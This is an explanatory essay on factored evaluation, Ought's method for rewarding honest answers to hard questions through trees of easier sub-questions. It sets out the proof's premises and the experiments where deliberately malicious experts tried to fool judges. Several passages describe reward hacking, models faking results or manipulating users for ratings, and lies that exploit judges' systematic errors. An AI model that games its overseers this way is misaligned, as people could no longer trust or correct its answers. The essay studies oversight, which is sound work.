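# Judging hard questions by rewarding honest answers to their sub-questions

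## Background: rewarding answers that cannot be checked

Factored evaluation is a way of deciding which of two answers to a hard question is better when the person deciding does not know enough to tell. That person asks easier questions on which the hard one depends. Other people or AI systems judge the answers to those questions in the same way, asking still easier questions until they reach ones whose answers a person can judge directly. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, described the method under this name in 2019, and its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, presented it at the EA Global conference that June. The method builds on proposals that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had been publishing since 2014.

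The method is meant to get honest work from experts whom nobody can supervise directly. Ought mainly had AI systems in mind, but the language models of 2019 could not answer complex questions, so it first tried the method with human participants.

### The delegation problem

The written version of the talk, Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, begins with someone who faces a decision, such as whether to have laser eye surgery, and can consult experts who know far more about it. The experts might be doctors, strangers on the internet who have had the operation or, eventually, machines. Ought assumes that they care only about the score the person gives their answers. The problem is to design the scoring so that they are as helpful as experts who sincerely want to help.

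Advice could be scored by its outcome, but for many decisions the outcome takes years to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether it was good. Stuhlmüller gave the example of choosing which charitable causes to support, where results can take ten years or more. The alternative is to score the reasoning behind the advice. But people consult experts because experts have more knowledge, or more capacity to think, than they do, so they cannot check all of the reasoning either.

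People already face versions of this problem. A donor who pays a university to find the best treatment for cancer wants dead ends ruled out quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want to publish papers and look impressive, and the donor cannot easily tell which motive led to a given report.

Treating experts as if they care only about their score is a deliberate simplification. Stuhlmüller said he expected to need further assumptions about them eventually. Ought also set aside inner alignment, a problem specific to machines. Even with a perfect scoring rule, a trained model may end up with aims other than the reward used to train it.

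Some tasks do not raise the delegation problem because they have a clear test of success. Ought calls these tasks closed. In Go, for example, the players count the territory on the board at the end. Increasing a company's revenue and persuading a man called Bob to buy a book are also closed tasks. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because judging the choice requires working out what Bob most needs help with and which kinds of help he would value. Designing a great board game is open-ended in the same way.

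The word "open-ended" covers two difficulties, and a question can have one without the other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents hand tasks to one another, lists them separately as verifiability and subjectivity. Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check a result, and it is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as it does for a compelling logo. Ought began its experiments with reading-comprehension questions, which are hard to verify for a judge who has not read the text but have right and wrong answers. Success on them would therefore be little evidence of success on questions of taste or value, which Ought planned to move on to later.

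### Why the score matters so much

For a person, the score in the delegation problem could be money, paid according to how the asker rates the work. For a model, it is a number called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or program assigns it a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This process repeats many times, and the adjustments don't take into account what the designers meant the reward to measure.

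If a judge cannot tell a true answer from a false one and picks at random, each wins half the time and training does not favour the truth. If the false answer sounds more confident and wins 60 per cent of the time, training makes confident falsehoods more common. This does not require any intent to deceive, and a more capable model is likely to find more ways of sounding right. A similar failure occurred in a boat-racing game, where a trained agent went round in circles collecting reward and lost the race.

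Tomašev and colleagues use "reward misspecification" for the designers' mistake of setting an imperfect or incomplete objective. When a system exploits the loopholes in that objective to score well while defeating the designers' intent, they call it "reward hacking".

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can compute the signal for playing a game, and a human can supply it for driving by demonstrating or by rating attempts. Neither method works for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because a single person can neither perform the task nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's performance. In practice, developers use a measurable proxy instead. User satisfaction, for instance, may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well until a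 model is trained hard on it. The model may then fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ought gives the example of Facebook's news feed, which could optimise the time people spent on the page but not the value they got from it.

So better models do not make the delegation problem go away. If the score is wrong, more capability goes into satisfying the wrong score.

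### What economics has to offer

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more and wants something different. In July 2019, Christiano, who was a donor to Ought and sat on its board, appealed for support for the organization. A reader asked whether there wasn't already a large literature on this problem.

Christiano agreed that it did, but thought little of it would help. He said economists usually consider cases where the principal can discover the truth or see the outcome of a decision, perhaps only in part or at some cost, and ask how best to set incentives. This suits a firm that wants profit, because the profit eventually shows up in the accounts. He knew of no work on cases with no external truth to appeal to, apart from negative results that economists use to justify assuming something else. He added that every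 working institution he could think of seemed to have at least one of three things: experts the principal trusts (or a principal who understands the area), a trusted person who can follow the expert's reasoning once someone explains it, or a way to monitor what works over time.

He offered this as his own impression of a large field. A more systematic search, on a slightly different question, had a broadly similar result. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a shrewd firm that profits from its customers' mistakes.

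Some findings from economics apply here, at least as warnings. The harder a task is to monitor, the more an agent can extract for itself, which economists call agency rent. Competition can reduce this rent, because a principal can auction the job among otherwise identical agents. Factored evaluation also makes agents compete, but this helps only if somebody can recognise the better answer, and the person asking cannot.

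### Judges, experts and question trees

Ought tries to supply the missing judgement by asking more questions. Below, an *expert* is a person or AI system that answers questions and, we assume, seeks only the reward for its answers. A *judge* is the person or model that chooses between answers to one question and so decides the reward. A *sub-question* is an easier question whose answer helps a judge decide a harder one.

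Stuhlmüller showed how these fit together with an example about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The question is whether the plan could have worked, according to its Wikipedia article. The experts have read the article, but the judge has not. One answer is that fundamental problems doomed the plan. The other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible to someone who has never heard of the project.

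The judge therefore asks for the best argument in favour of one answer over the other, and receives the argument that *MythBusters*, a television programme, proved that one can build a boat out of pykrete. A second judge is asked how strong that argument is, and sees only this sub-question and two rival answers: that the argument is strong, and that certain claims refute it. The second judge cannot settle this directly either, and splits it into whether the claims are true and whether, if true, they refute the argument. Eventually some judge has to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that the material would work at full scale, by choosing between two quotations from the article. In one, the makers find pykrete bulletproof. In the other, they build a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The second quotation plainly answers the question, and a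 judge can choose it without knowing any naval history.

The hard question, its sub-questions and their sub-questions form a *question tree*. The smallest questions are at the bottom, and a judge decides them without asking further sub-questions. Each judge needs to see only one question, the rival answers to it and the answers to its sub-questions. If the experts were a language model in training, the two answers to each question would be two samples from the model, and the judge's choice would determine the reward.

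The demonstration fell short of this in how it rewarded the experts. Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible and the other to trick the judge, and it rewarded the second based on whether the trick worked. When the moderator asked whether the honest expert received any reward, Stuhlmüller said not yet, and that Ought was relying on participants to do the right thing. The experiment could therefore test whether judges spot a deceiver, but not whether the reward alone makes an expert honest.

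### Judging answers instead of producing them

Question trees can also produce answers, and Ought used them that way first. It calls this factored generation. In a later report from 2019, Ought explains how this differs from factored evaluation, using the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" In factored generation, the participant must return a list, and might do so by giving each half of the sentence to a helper and joining the two lists. In factored evaluation, the participant is given two existing answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

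Ought switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019 and gave four reasons. One was that if experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them as they are rather than rebuild their abilities out of small pieces. This applies especially to machine-learning systems, which usually perform best when trained on a whole task at once.

Ought's second reason was that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. But a Sudoku is a closed task with a mechanical test, so it is weak support for a claim about open-ended questions, whose answers Ought itself says a layperson cannot check. It remains to be shown that checking is easier than finding for those questions too.

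The third reason came from experience with factored generation, which needed enormous trees to break up any interesting task. Ought considered shrinking the trees by having an expert answer for a whole branch at once, then expanding only the branches where an adversary expected trouble. The adversary wins by finding a case in which the breakdown fails. This scheme is already close to factored evaluation, because experts give whole answers and adversaries attack them. Switching to factored evaluation did not solve the size problem, since Ought reports in the same document that trees grew too large there as well.

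The last reason matters most for training. Factored generation produces a demonstration of what to do. A model that cannot copy the demonstration exactly will depart from it, and the demonstration alone does not show which departures are serious. Training therefore also needs a measure of the distance between the model's output and the demonstration. Factored evaluation compares two outputs and determines which is better, so it provides a reward function that a model can train on whether or not it can imitate anyone. Ought expected systems in real use to combine the two methods.

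### Where the idea came from

In December 2014, Christiano proposed an AI agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action it expects its human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so its decisions are no better than the less able of the two could make. The proposal works best with a very smart overseer, which leaves the problem of finding one.

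Christiano's answer was to bootstrap. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself, and that agent can then help supervise one slightly smarter again. Hugh consults Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. He also oversees the help Arthur gives him, again with Arthur's help if he wants it, and so on. Hugh doesn't have to oversee every step himself, because he rates only a sample of the proposals and a model learns from those ratings to predict the rest. Arthur is not much help at first, but as the ratings accumulate, Hugh and Arthur together become a better overseer than Hugh was alone, and Arthur learns from their joint oversight.

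*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) points out that even an overseer smarter than the agent can find it difficult to reward the agent well. The reward works as intended if it is an efficient estimate of the true value of the agent's action, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict the estimate's errors. A smarter overseer may still fail to provide such an estimate, because the agent may know something about its own work that the overseer has missed.

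In his slides on bootstrapping, Christiano (2017) called producing the reward function the key challenge. His procedure starts with an expert who trains a weak agent by imitation. A year later, Christiano and colleagues published iterated amplification, in which a model learns from a person assisted by copies of that model. Ought regarded factored evaluation as effectively the same scheme, with reinforcement learning in place of imitation.

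The two proposals differ in emphasis, though. The 2014 proposal moves over time from weaker agents to stronger ones, and each overseer faces an agent only slightly stronger than itself. A question tree moves from harder questions to easier ones, and the experts can be far stronger than the judge at every level. The judge can still do the job because the questions get smaller. Stuhlmüller nevertheless used Christiano's word, "bootstrap", when he said that given good incentives for the smaller questions at each step, "we can bootstrap our way to ...".

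Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* discusses using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It says the key question for any chain of such evaluations is whether it ever "bottoms out" in behaviour simple enough for a human to understand and evaluate. In the Habakkuk example, the chain ended with two quotations from an encyclopaedia.

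## The argument and its five premises

The argument for factored evaluation starts with questions a judge can settle by looking and builds up, level by level, to a question no judge could settle alone. The Habakkuk example goes in the opposite direction.

### Laser eye surgery from the bottom up

Ought's main example is the choice between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert says no to surgery, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. A person with no medical knowledge can't tell which expert to reward.

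The same person can judge a much smaller question, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. One expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and the other answers "fraud, cancer risk". The judge reads the posts and rewards the list that matches them better. If people wrote about their looks, the price and the side effects, the first list wins. The judge doesn't need to decide whether the posters are right, because the question is only about what they wrote. A judge can check a list of the factors in the most recent clinical trial the same way.

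The question one level up is which factors the person *should* consider. One answer begins "fraud, mutations" and its rival begins "appearance, effectiveness". No single document settles this, but the judge now has the lists from the posts and the trial. If the posts discuss appearance, the trial reports effectiveness and neither mentions mutations, the judge rewards the second answer. This step takes some judgement. All ten posts might leave out a rare condition that makes surgery unsuitable for this person, and the judge would then reward an incomplete answer even though both lists were accurate.

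The next question is how surgery and glasses compare on the chosen factors. Ought gives no rival answers here, so suppose one expert says that surgery costs more at first, saves money later and carries a small risk of lasting harm. The other says that it is cheaper from the first year and carries no risk. The judge asks about one factor at a time, such as what the clinic charges or how many patients in the trial had complications. Other judges can check the answers against a price list and a table of results. If the table records any lasting complications, the claim of no risk is false, and the first expert gets the reward.

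The judge now knows which factors matter and how the two options compare on each, but still has to weigh them to reach a decision. A judge who can't bear any risk to their eyesight will reward the expert who said no, while one who breaks a pair of glasses every few months may reward the expert who said yes. Ought intends this, since the ideal answer should reflect how the person asking weighs different kinds of reasons.

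### What counts as a good incentive

A reward rule gives a *good incentive* for a question if the better answer has a higher expected reward than any worse one. The expected reward is the average over the judges who might receive the question and over the variation in each judge's decisions. The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 to the answer the judge picks and 0 to the other. If the judge picks the better answer with probability p, the expected reward is p for that answer and 1 − p for the other, so the incentive is good when p is more than 1/2. The difference between these expected rewards, 2p − 1, is the *margin*. If the judge picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, the margin is 0.2.

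The definition covers every worse answer because an average over them would not be enough. A judge might see through nine false answers out of ten but find the tenth more convincing than the truth. This judge would do well on a test with randomly drawn false answers, but would create a bad incentive, because an expert who seeks reward would give the tenth answer every time.

"Better" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the judge's choice. If it meant "whichever answer the judge picks", every reward rule would give a good incentive. For a factual question, the better answer is the true one. For an open-ended question, it might be the answer the asker would choose if they knew everything the experts know. The rest of the argument is easiest to follow with factual questions, because nobody disputes the standard for them.

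Rewarding answers by comparison adds a complication, because an answer's reward then depends on its rival. Suppose the true answer to a question is 25. A judge prefers 25 to 26 in 60 per cent of cases, and 25 to 30 equally often, but prefers 26 to 30 in 90 per cent of cases. An expert whose rival always says 30 does better by saying 26 than by saying 25. That advantage isn't stable, because the rival can switch to 25 and win more often than not. If both experts say 25, neither can gain by changing answers, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human reward one of them. They hope that at every Nash equilibrium both systems try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they know of no theory that guarantees training will settle at such an equilibrium.

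A judge can also rate a single answer instead of comparing two. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the aim as finding the answer that an assisted overseer approves of most. For ratings, the same definition requires the better answer to have the higher expected rating.

### The five premises

The argument needs five premises.

1. On each smallest question, the judge picks the better answer over any worse one more often than not.
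2. Each harder question has sub-questions whose true answers let its judge do the same.
3. Each expert gives the answer that earns the most on its own question, whatever effect this has on rewards elsewhere in the tree.
4. The experts can find the true answers to the sub-questions that judges ask.
5. The failures that remain do not build up enough to tip any judge towards a worse answer.

Premise 1 is the only one that concerns a judge working alone. In the surgery example it covers the person reading ten posts.

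Premise 2, which concerns how questions fit together, is more demanding than it may look. True sub-answers must leave the judge with more than a 50 per cent chance of picking the better of two answers. If they raise that chance from 30 to 45 per cent, they have helped a good deal, but the worse answer still earns more reward. Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification requires less of sub-questions because it trains by imitation. The sub-answers only have to help a little, since the model can learn from even a slightly better answer.

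Suitable sub-questions have to exist, and somebody also has to think of them. The judge can hand part of this work to the experts. In one strategy that participants tried, which Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) attributes to Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the two answers, and then follows it. The choice of procedure becomes one more question in the tree, with its own rival answers and reward. The most disputed part of the argument is whether hard questions do divide in this way.

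Premise 3 requires that an expert who answers a question about clinic prices has no stake in which side wins the question about surgery. In a debate, the same system usually argues for its answer from start to finish, so it has an incentive to defend at step seven a lie it told at step two. Irving and colleagues consider a variant that removes this incentive by using a separate pair of agents for each step. But a human then has to judge each step on its merits, which may be much harder than judging the whole exchange. They compare this to Go, where an amateur can count the score and see who won but can't tell which moves were mistakes. Factored evaluation has the same difficulty. Rewarding each question separately makes premise 3 more plausible, but the method then depends on premise 2 to make the questions in the middle of the tree possible to judge.

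Premise 4 concerns the experts' ability to answer. A reward can give an expert a reason to tell the truth, but the expert still has to know it. If no expert knows how many patients had complications, the answer with the highest reward will still be a guess.

Premise 5 is included because the other four will not hold perfectly. Sometimes a judge misreads, an expert makes a mistake, or a sub-question is irrelevant.

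### The proof

A question's height is the number of levels below it. A smallest question has height 0, a question that depends only on smallest questions has height 1, and so on. The height must be finite, so every branch must end with a judge who chooses without asking anything further, as Ought required in its experiments. The claim is that every question in such a tree has a good incentive. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim holds at height 0 and that if it holds up to any given height, it also holds one level higher.

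Premise 1 is that, at height 0, the judge picks the better answer over any worse one more often than not, which is all a good incentive requires.

Now suppose that every question up to some height has a good incentive, and take a question one level higher. By premise 2, its judge has suitable sub-questions. Each of these is lower in the tree, so by assumption its true answer earns more than any false one. The experts can find that true answer (premise 4), and they give whichever answer earns the most on the current question (premise 3), so the judge receives true sub-answers. By the second half of premise 2, a judge with true sub-answers picks the better answer more often than not, so this question has a good incentive too.

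Since the claim holds at height 0, it holds at height 1, then at height 2, and eventually for the hard question at the top. The person asking can then offer an expert a good incentive. To get a good answer, they also need premises 3 and 4 to apply to the hard question too, so an expert must be able to find its true answer and must give the answer that earns the most.

Stuhlmüller's talk went directly from good incentives on the smaller questions to a good incentive on the larger one. Premises 2, 3 and 4 supply the reasoning in between. If any of them fails at some level, the incentive on the larger question can reward the wrong answer even if the incentives on all the smaller questions are excellent.

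The proof has not needed premise 5 so far because it treated the other premises as exact. Suppose that a judge with true sub-answers picks the better answer with probability p, but that with probability e at least one sub-answer is false. In the worst case, a false sub-answer always misleads the judge. The judge then picks the better answer with probability (1 − e)p, which must stay above 1/2. If p is 0.8, e must be below 0.375. Premise 5 is the assumption that e stays below the limit at every level, however many levels the tree has. Whether it does depends on how errors combine from one level to the next, which needs a separate calculation.

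### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to illustrate debate, and it also works for factored evaluation. One expert says there are 25 primes up to 100 and another says 26. The judge knows what a prime is but doesn't want to test a hundred numbers.

The judge asks two sub-questions: how many primes are there from 1 to 50, and how many from 51 to 100? The true answers, 15 and 10, add up to 25, so the judge rewards the first expert. If somebody disputes one of these counts, another judge settles it in the same way, by asking for the counts in each half of that range. The halving continues until the range contains a single number. A judge can test that number directly by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because any number up to 100 that isn't prime, except 1, has one of these as a smaller factor.

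The expert who said 26 loses because any two counts that add up to 26 must include at least one mistake. A false total therefore always needs a false count somewhere below it. The table shows one way the extra prime could appear at each level of the tree.

| Range | True count | False count | How the false count divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
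| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 | none: the judge tests 91 |

The number 91 is 7 × 13, although it looks prime to many people. An expert who calls it prime loses to one who doesn't. That lie earns nothing, so the experts on the range 89–91 have no one to back up a count of 2. A judge who receives the true counts for 89–90 and 91 will reward a count of 1. The same reasoning applies in each row above. The expert who said 26 needed someone at every level to give a false answer, and each of them would have lost reward by doing so.

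Premises 1 and 2 always hold in this example. A judge who divides correctly will always test a single number correctly, and adding two correct counts gives the correct total. Few real questions are this simple. For example, people don't decide whether to have surgery by adding up the factors in ten Reddit posts.

The example also shows that premise 4 can fail even when the judge can do their part. Suppose the range runs up to numbers with 200 binary digits. The judge's work barely grows, because a dispute ends after about 200 halvings and one test, and fast methods exist for testing a single large number. But the experts also need the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with n binary digits. For 200 digits that is 2^100, or more than 10^30 steps, which no expert could finish. Two experts might then offer different estimates,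 and neither could say in which half the other had gone wrong. The same thing can happen in an ordinary argument that contains a false step nobody can find.

Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for debate. With perfect play and a suitable judge who works quickly, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single proposed solution without a debate can handle only the smaller class NP (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the two classes differ). They describe the result as an analogy, because they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes a judge chosen to fit each problem and debaters with unlimited computing power, which amounts to assuming the premises about judges and the premise about what experts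 can find. Given those premises, the induction can go further than anyone is likely to need, so any limit in practice will come from the premises.

### Why incentives come before accuracy

The proof is about what experts gain by telling the truth, not how often judges are right. Judges can still be wrong even when experts gain by being honest.

Suppose the ranges 1–50 and 51–100 each have one honest expert, one committed liar, and a careless judge who picks the true count over a false one only 60 per cent of the time. The top judge uses the counts these two judges pick. If the two lower judges err independently, the top judge receives two true counts only 36 per cent of the time. Ought's human experiments had this structure, so they depended directly on the judges' accuracy.

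If an expert who cares only about reward replaces the liar, both experts on each range learn to give the true count, because a true count beats a false one 60 per cent of the time. The judges below are as careless as before, but the experts no longer give them false counts, so the judge at the top receives 15 and 10 nearly every time.

Careless judges slow this learning down, because training has to distinguish the true answer's lead from chance variation. With a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, the expected lead in wins equals one standard deviation of that variation after about 25 comparisons. At 51 per cent, this takes about 2,500. The incentive is good in both cases, but with the second judge the money could easily run out before the lead stood out from chance variation.

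### Trusting answers that nobody has judged

In factored evaluation, a judge can use the answers to sub-questions without waiting for a verdict on them. In the example of the primes up to 100, the judge at the top asks only two sub-questions and can add up the replies straight away. The replies are trustworthy because the experts gave them knowing they might be judged. If a judge had to wait for a verdict on every sub-answer, the method would take far too much work, since the full tree contains 199 questions, 100 about single numbers and 99 about ranges.

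Suppose judges examine one sub-answer in a hundred, at random, and every other answer earns the same flat amount. With a margin of 0.2, a true answer earns 0.002 more on average than a false one, which is enough reason for an expert who seeks only reward to answer truthfully. This incentive fails if something else, such as a bonus for sounding confident, adds more than 0.002 to the reward for the false answer. It also fails if the expert can tell in advance which answers a judge will examine, because the expert then needs to be truthful only about those. Christiano's 2014 proposal relied on sampling in the same way.

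Examining an answer also takes little work, because the judge can rely on unexamined answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues train models in this way, with each round carrying out one step of the breakdown. The model first learns to copy a person's answers to questions the person can answer without help, and each later round lets the person answer slightly harder ones. Training therefore follows the order of the induction. Early in training, the sub-answers to harder questions are bad, so the model learns mistakes that later rounds have to correct.

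The 2018 experiments give some evidence that they can. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of up to 64 items. A hand-written program stood in for the person and split each question into two with about half as many repetitions, the second starting from the answer to the first. At each level of difficulty, the program with the model's help was slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because the program needed several correct answers at once. Even so, across five tasks of this sort, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. Christiano and colleagues caution that the experiments don't test whether people can divide real questions, since the program always divided the questions in these tasks correctly. The model also learned by imitation, without rewards, so the result is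 evidence about whether errors build up (premise 5) but not about the incentives.

When a dispute does need checking, one branch may be enough. After one of its trees had run for over two months without finishing, Ought let the honest and malicious experts agree on a single path to explore, with each yielding to the other's answers elsewhere. In the table above, the path from 26 down to the number 91 includes 7 of the 199 questions. This works if every false answer has a false sub-answer beneath it and the honest expert knows where to find it.

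After training, the judging can stop. Irving and colleagues note that a trained debater can state its answer without a debate. But the expert's answers can be trusted only on the kinds of question where it could have lost reward during training. For example, an expert trained only on questions about whole ranges of numbers has never lost reward for wrongly calling 91 prime. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to include every sub-question that comes up along the way, as well as the questions people care about, and they make the system's designer responsible for choosing them.

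## Whether small questions can be judged correctly

Some of the smallest questions are easy to judge. If the question is whether 91 is prime, the judge can divide by 7 and see that it isn't. In most trees, though, the judge would have to read a few lines of text and decide what they show. Premise 1 covers every smallest question, so it can be false even if the judge does well on most of them.

### Random mistakes and systematic errors

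Suppose two judges, Anna and Ben, each judge the same hundred questions many times. Anna picks the true answer 60 per cent of the time on every question. Ben picks it every time on 90 of the questions and never on the other ten, so his average accuracy is 90 per cent. If Anna is the judge, an expert that seeks only reward does best by telling the truth on all hundred questions. If Ben is the judge, the same expert learns to give false answers to the ten he gets wrong, and further training only makes it do so more consistently.

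Anna's mistakes are random and only slow the training down. Ben's mistakes are systematic, meaning he gets particular questions wrong nearly every time. On those questions the margin is negative, and asking him again doesn't help.

In practice many judges share the work, so one judge's fixed belief can act like a random mistake. If 40 per cent of judges are sure that 91 is prime, an expert who doesn't know which judge will get the question still wins more often by saying that it isn't. If 60 per cent are sure, the expert wins more often by saying that it is. The incentive to answer honestly therefore depends on how many judges make the same mistake about the same question. A majority vote removes mistakes that few judges share, but it makes widely shared ones more likely to decide the result.

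A judge can also score well on average and still be fooled by a few kinds of lie. Irving and colleagues saw this in a small debate experiment. Two programs looked at a picture of a handwritten digit, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to a third program that acted as judge. When the judge received six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were spread over many different pairs of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures, but the lies that still worked clustered on 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to the dark patch where an 8 would have had a stroke.

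Training on human approval should have a similar effect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that when AI systems that do safety research learn from what human reviewers approve, their mistakes become concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, premise 1 depends on how often a judge resists the best lie a motivated expert can find, and the judge's average success rate on ordinary mistakes will overestimate this.

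### Ought's game with record reviews

Ought's experiments in 2019 came close to measuring this, because they used one honest expert and one malicious expert who tried to deceive the judge. A typical question was what the author of a review in the music magazine Pitchfork thought of the album. Both experts saw the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words.

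The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then chose between those two answers under the same rules, and so on down the tree. The experts could say anything they liked about the review, but they could not misquote it or lie about where a quotation appeared, so the quotations were the only thing a judge could accept without checking.

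Ought wanted to show that judges would consistently pick the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert. After several months, it reported that it had not yet shown this. It published no win rate, so this is better read as a lack of evidence than as a measured failure.

Part of the trouble was that games grew too large to finish. In the most extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments and asked 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the judge at the top still had no answer to select. Ought responded with a rule it called Most Interesting Branch, under which the experts explore only one agreed path. This saves work but leaves most judges untested. One of the smallest questions off the chosen path could have a terrible incentive without anyone noticing.

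Ought had also expected participants to develop good questioning strategies as they tried to win. Some participants split each expert's answer into separate claims and demanded evidence for each. Others asked the experts to estimate the probability that each answer was the better one and to say which parts of it were likely to mislead. Ought concluded that no strategy was sufficient on its own and that many were too specific to the game's rules or to record reviews to be useful elsewhere.

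This makes it hard to say what the 2019 games imply for premise 1. When a malicious expert won, a judge at the bottom might have misread a quotation, or a judge higher up might have asked the wrong questions. Ought saw that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and it began giving the same task to several people and taking a vote. It also decided to test the parts of the method separately, starting with single-layer trees.

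### One step of an argument at a time

The next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), had no questioning. Participants judged finished arguments about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. Whether they thought it true or false, the same expert then wrote an argument for it, supporting the main claim with smaller claims and each smaller claim with quotations. Another expert tried to undermine each step, but could use only quotations from the review.

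Each judge saw a single step and gave a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought then applied a weakest-step rule, which counted the main claim as true only if the judges found every step in its argument likely to be valid.

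The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 argument trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Ought tested each tree at three depths. At depth 0 the judge saw only the main claim, and at depth 1 the judge also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the tree also contained the smaller claims and had about four steps on average. The table gives the best results at each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly.

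| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because the method accepted only two claims. When participants had to guess whether a bare claim was true, they were right for 20 of the original 51 trees, slightly worse than chance. Quotations clearly helped. Ought could not say whether the smaller claims at depth 2 helped further, because a single tree changes the accuracy by two percentage points and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read than those at depth 1.

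The figures also make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. Several people had judged each step, so Ought had to choose which percentile of their judgements to use and how high it had to be. For each depth, it picked the pair of settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2, it used the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest judgement anyone gave, and required it to exceed 23 per cent, so one very sceptical judge could cause the whole argument to be rejected.

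More ordinary settings did worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, though recall rose to 0.50. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision was again 0.60, recall was 0.25 and accuracy was 0.55. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The most sceptical judge was so useful because the others believed too much. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, but the average probability they gave was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert knew the claim was false. This is a systematic error, like Ben's. It does less damage to factored evaluation than it did to this experiment, because factored evaluation asks a judge to compare two answers, and a habit of believing whatever one reads favours neither. Judges also gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones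 on the whole, so an expert rewarded in proportion to those probabilities would have gained on average by telling the truth. As with Ben, though, lying can still earn a higher reward on particular claims even when honesty does better on average.

### Why false claims got through

To find out what went wrong, Ought looked closely at the mistakes made under the 50 per cent threshold. It counted 9 false positives, which are false claims that the method accepted, and 12 false negatives, which are true claims that it rejected. (The precision it gives for that setting implies 8 false positives, a small discrepancy that changes nothing here.)

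One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, which mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence of their age was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert could quote only about 200. Ought describes the general pattern as one in which the false claim looks more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review.

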